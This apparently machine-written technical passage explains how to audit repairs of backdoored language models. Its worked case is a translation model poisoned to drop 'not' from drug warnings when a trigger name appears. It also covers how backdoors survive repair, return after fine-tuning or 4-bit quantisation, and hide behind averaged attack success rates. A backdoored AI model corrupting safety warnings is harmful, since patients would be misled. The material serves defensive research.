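Testers should also run the usual quality tests on the repaired model and check that it still refuses harmful requests. Kim and colleagues used 749 such requests. General quality scores barely change when a single word is wrong, so testers should add sentences on which the repair is likely to cause errors. If the attack made the model drop "not", they can test sentences such as "Do take with food", both with and without the trigger. If the model now writes "Do not take with food", the repair has overcorrected.

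An average KL divergence can hide the same damage. Suppose the repair lowers the probability of a correct "not" on ordinary leaflets from 0.98 to 0.70. Counting all other tokens as one, the KL divergence at that position is

$$0.98 \ln\frac{0.98}{0.70} + 0.02 \ln\frac{0.02}{0.30} \approx 0.28$$

The average over a 25-token sentence with no other changes is 0.011, well below the 0.03 that Kim and colleagues measured for NEEDLE on Gemma, the smallest shift in their comparison. The tester should report the largest shift at any position as well as the average.

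### A worked audit

Suppose a translation model drops the "not" from warnings when a leaflet contains a certain drug's brand name. The defender overwrites the backdoor, then tests the model on new leaflets, some of which use the drug's generic name instead.

| Test | Leaflets with a missing "not" | Rate | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand name, before repair | 276 of 300 | 92% | 88.4% to 94.6% |
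| Brand name, after repair | 0 of 300 | 0% | below 1.0% |
| Generic name, after repair | 9 of 300 | 3% | 1.6% to 5.6% |
| Other drugs, after repair | 8 of 1,000 | 0.8% | 0.4% to 1.6% |

The second row uses the limit for zero failures. The other intervals come from Wilson's formula, where $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $z = 1.96$:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

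The model passes the test for the brand name. At the ordinary omission rate of 0.8%, 300 leaflets would contain 2.4 omissions on average and none about 9% of the time, so zero is a plausible result for a normal model. But it is also a mild reason to check whether the model has started adding "not" where it doesn't belong in leaflets about this drug.

The generic name is a problem because its omission rate is almost four times the ordinary one. Of the 17 omissions in the last two rows, nine are in the 300 generic-name leaflets. If the true rates were equal, the chance of nine or more falling there would be about 0.7%.

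That is strong evidence if the tester had planned to test only this one rewording. But if the tester tried 20 rewordings and picked the worst, the chance of getting at least one such result by luck could be as high as 14%, and the tester would need to repeat the test on new leaflets.

If the test was planned, its result means the repair is incomplete. If the measured rates are right, 10,000 leaflets with the generic name would contain about 220 more missing negations than 10,000 leaflets about other drugs. The defender should add the generic name to the overwriting data and run the repair again. The next audit should use new leaflets and at least one new rewording, because the generic name will then be part of the training data.

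Nobody tested the generic name before the repair, so the 3% could be what remains of a much higher rate, or the repair could have caused it. The verdict is the same either way, but knowing which happened would help the defender choose the next repair.

### Suppressed or gone

A repair may suppress a backdoor without removing it, leaving most of what the model learned from the poison in its weights. A small later change can then bring the behaviour back. If the repair removed the backdoor, the model would have to learn it from the beginning, as a clean model would. An ordinary test of attack success rate (ASR) can't distinguish these cases, since the rate may be zero in both.

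The clearest evidence that backdoors can return after a repair comes from image classifiers. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained repaired classifiers a little further on data that included a few poisoned examples. With two of the best existing repairs, the attack success rate climbed back to about 82% and 85% on average. It stayed low in clean models given the same training, and in models whose backdoors had been overwritten using the true trigger and correct labels. This is a good reason to prefer overwriting when the trigger is known.

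*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) measured how quickly a backdoor could be taught again after a repair. In one test, a clean model needed 15 passes over the poisoned data to reach an ASR of 82%, while repaired models exceeded that after three to six. In another test, three passes brought the ASR to 76% after one type of repair but only 2% after another. *Selective Amnesia* (2022) describes its method as disabling a backdoor without removing every trace of it.

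Most evidence of relearning in language models concerns unlearned knowledge rather than backdoors. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) found that training on a small amount of related public text could make a model produce supposedly forgotten passages, even when that text didn't contain them. In a simplified test on Llama-2-7B, the model became more likely to write "Mark" after "Anthony" as it relearned "Anthony". *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning tended to bring back forgotten content, and its subtitle calls syntax the "hidden driver" of such failures. In *BLUR* (2025), relearning was stronger when the new training data overlapped more with the data used for unlearning.

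If backdoors behave the same way, fine-tuning a repaired translation model on more drug leaflets is a harder test than fine-tuning it on general conversations. The tester should fine-tune on the kind of data later developers are likely to use, then repeat the audit. Giving a clean reference model the same training would show whether any increase in missing negations comes from the new data or the old backdoor.

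Measurements inside a model can show that part of a backdoor remains after a repair, but not how dangerous it is. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the weight changes made by poisoned and clean fine-tuning in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which writes text about images. A few directions in the poisoned changes had almost no counterpart in the clean ones, and removing them brought the attack success rate close to zero. Four existing repairs left at least 93% of the squared size of the weight changes along those directions, while Yang and colleagues' method left at most 17%.

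After one kind of repair, Huang and colleagues' agent stopped carrying out the dummy backdoor's action, but its output still stated every time that it had recognised the trigger. In one example of the original backdoor, a repaired model's output was normal, although its middle layers still favoured some words related to the trigger. When the trigger is a real drug name, a repaired model still has to recognise it, so the test is whether the name still affects the "not".

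### Rounding the weights

Quantisation saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a small number of values. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the distance between those values as

$$s = \frac{\max|W|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $N$ is the number of bits and $\max|W|$ the largest weight. If the largest weight is 0.8, the step is 0.00625 at 8 bits and 0.1 at 4 bits. Suppose a repair changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. At 8 bits, the two values round to about 0.519 and 0.538, so most of the change survives. At 4 bits, both round to 0.5 and the change disappears. If this happens to most of the changed weights, the quantised model is nearly the same as it would have been without the repair.

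*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) measured this effect in language models that had unlearned certain texts. Models trained with unlearning methods that tried to protect their other abilities retained 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantisation. The method in *KUDA* (2026) still worked at both 8 and 4 bits, though the model lost some general ability at 4 bits. These results are about knowledge too, but rounding affects any small weight change in the same way, including one that restores a "not". The tester should therefore audit the quantised model that people will run as well as the full-precision original.

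### Averages and fixed responses

A mean ASR over several attacks can be low even though one attack still works. If a repair leaves ASRs of 0% for five backdoors and 30% for a sixth, the mean is 5%, but a model containing the sixth still has a serious fault. NEEDLE's mean of 5% on Qwen includes one attack with an ASR of 15.5%. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that its repair lowered the mean ASR from 95% to 1% across twelve groups of tests. Nearly all of the remaining ASR came from one type of attack, which still had an ASR of 4% to 5%. A published comparison is more useful if it gives the worst result for each method and the number of tests behind it.

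An attack success rate (ASR) of 0% on a backdoor that produces a fixed response is weak evidence that the same repair would fix a token-level fault, such as a missing "not". A fixed response such as "You are stupid!" is easy to count, rarely appears by accident, and changes the whole answer, which gives a repair a strong signal to work with. A missing "not" affects only one position in an output that is different for every input, and it has to be distinguished from ordinary omissions.

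A defender can test the repair by fine-tuning a copy of a trusted model to drop "not" after a known, harmless trigger, then applying the repair and the full audit to that copy. This shows whether the repair can fix this kind of fault, although the real backdoor may be harder to remove.
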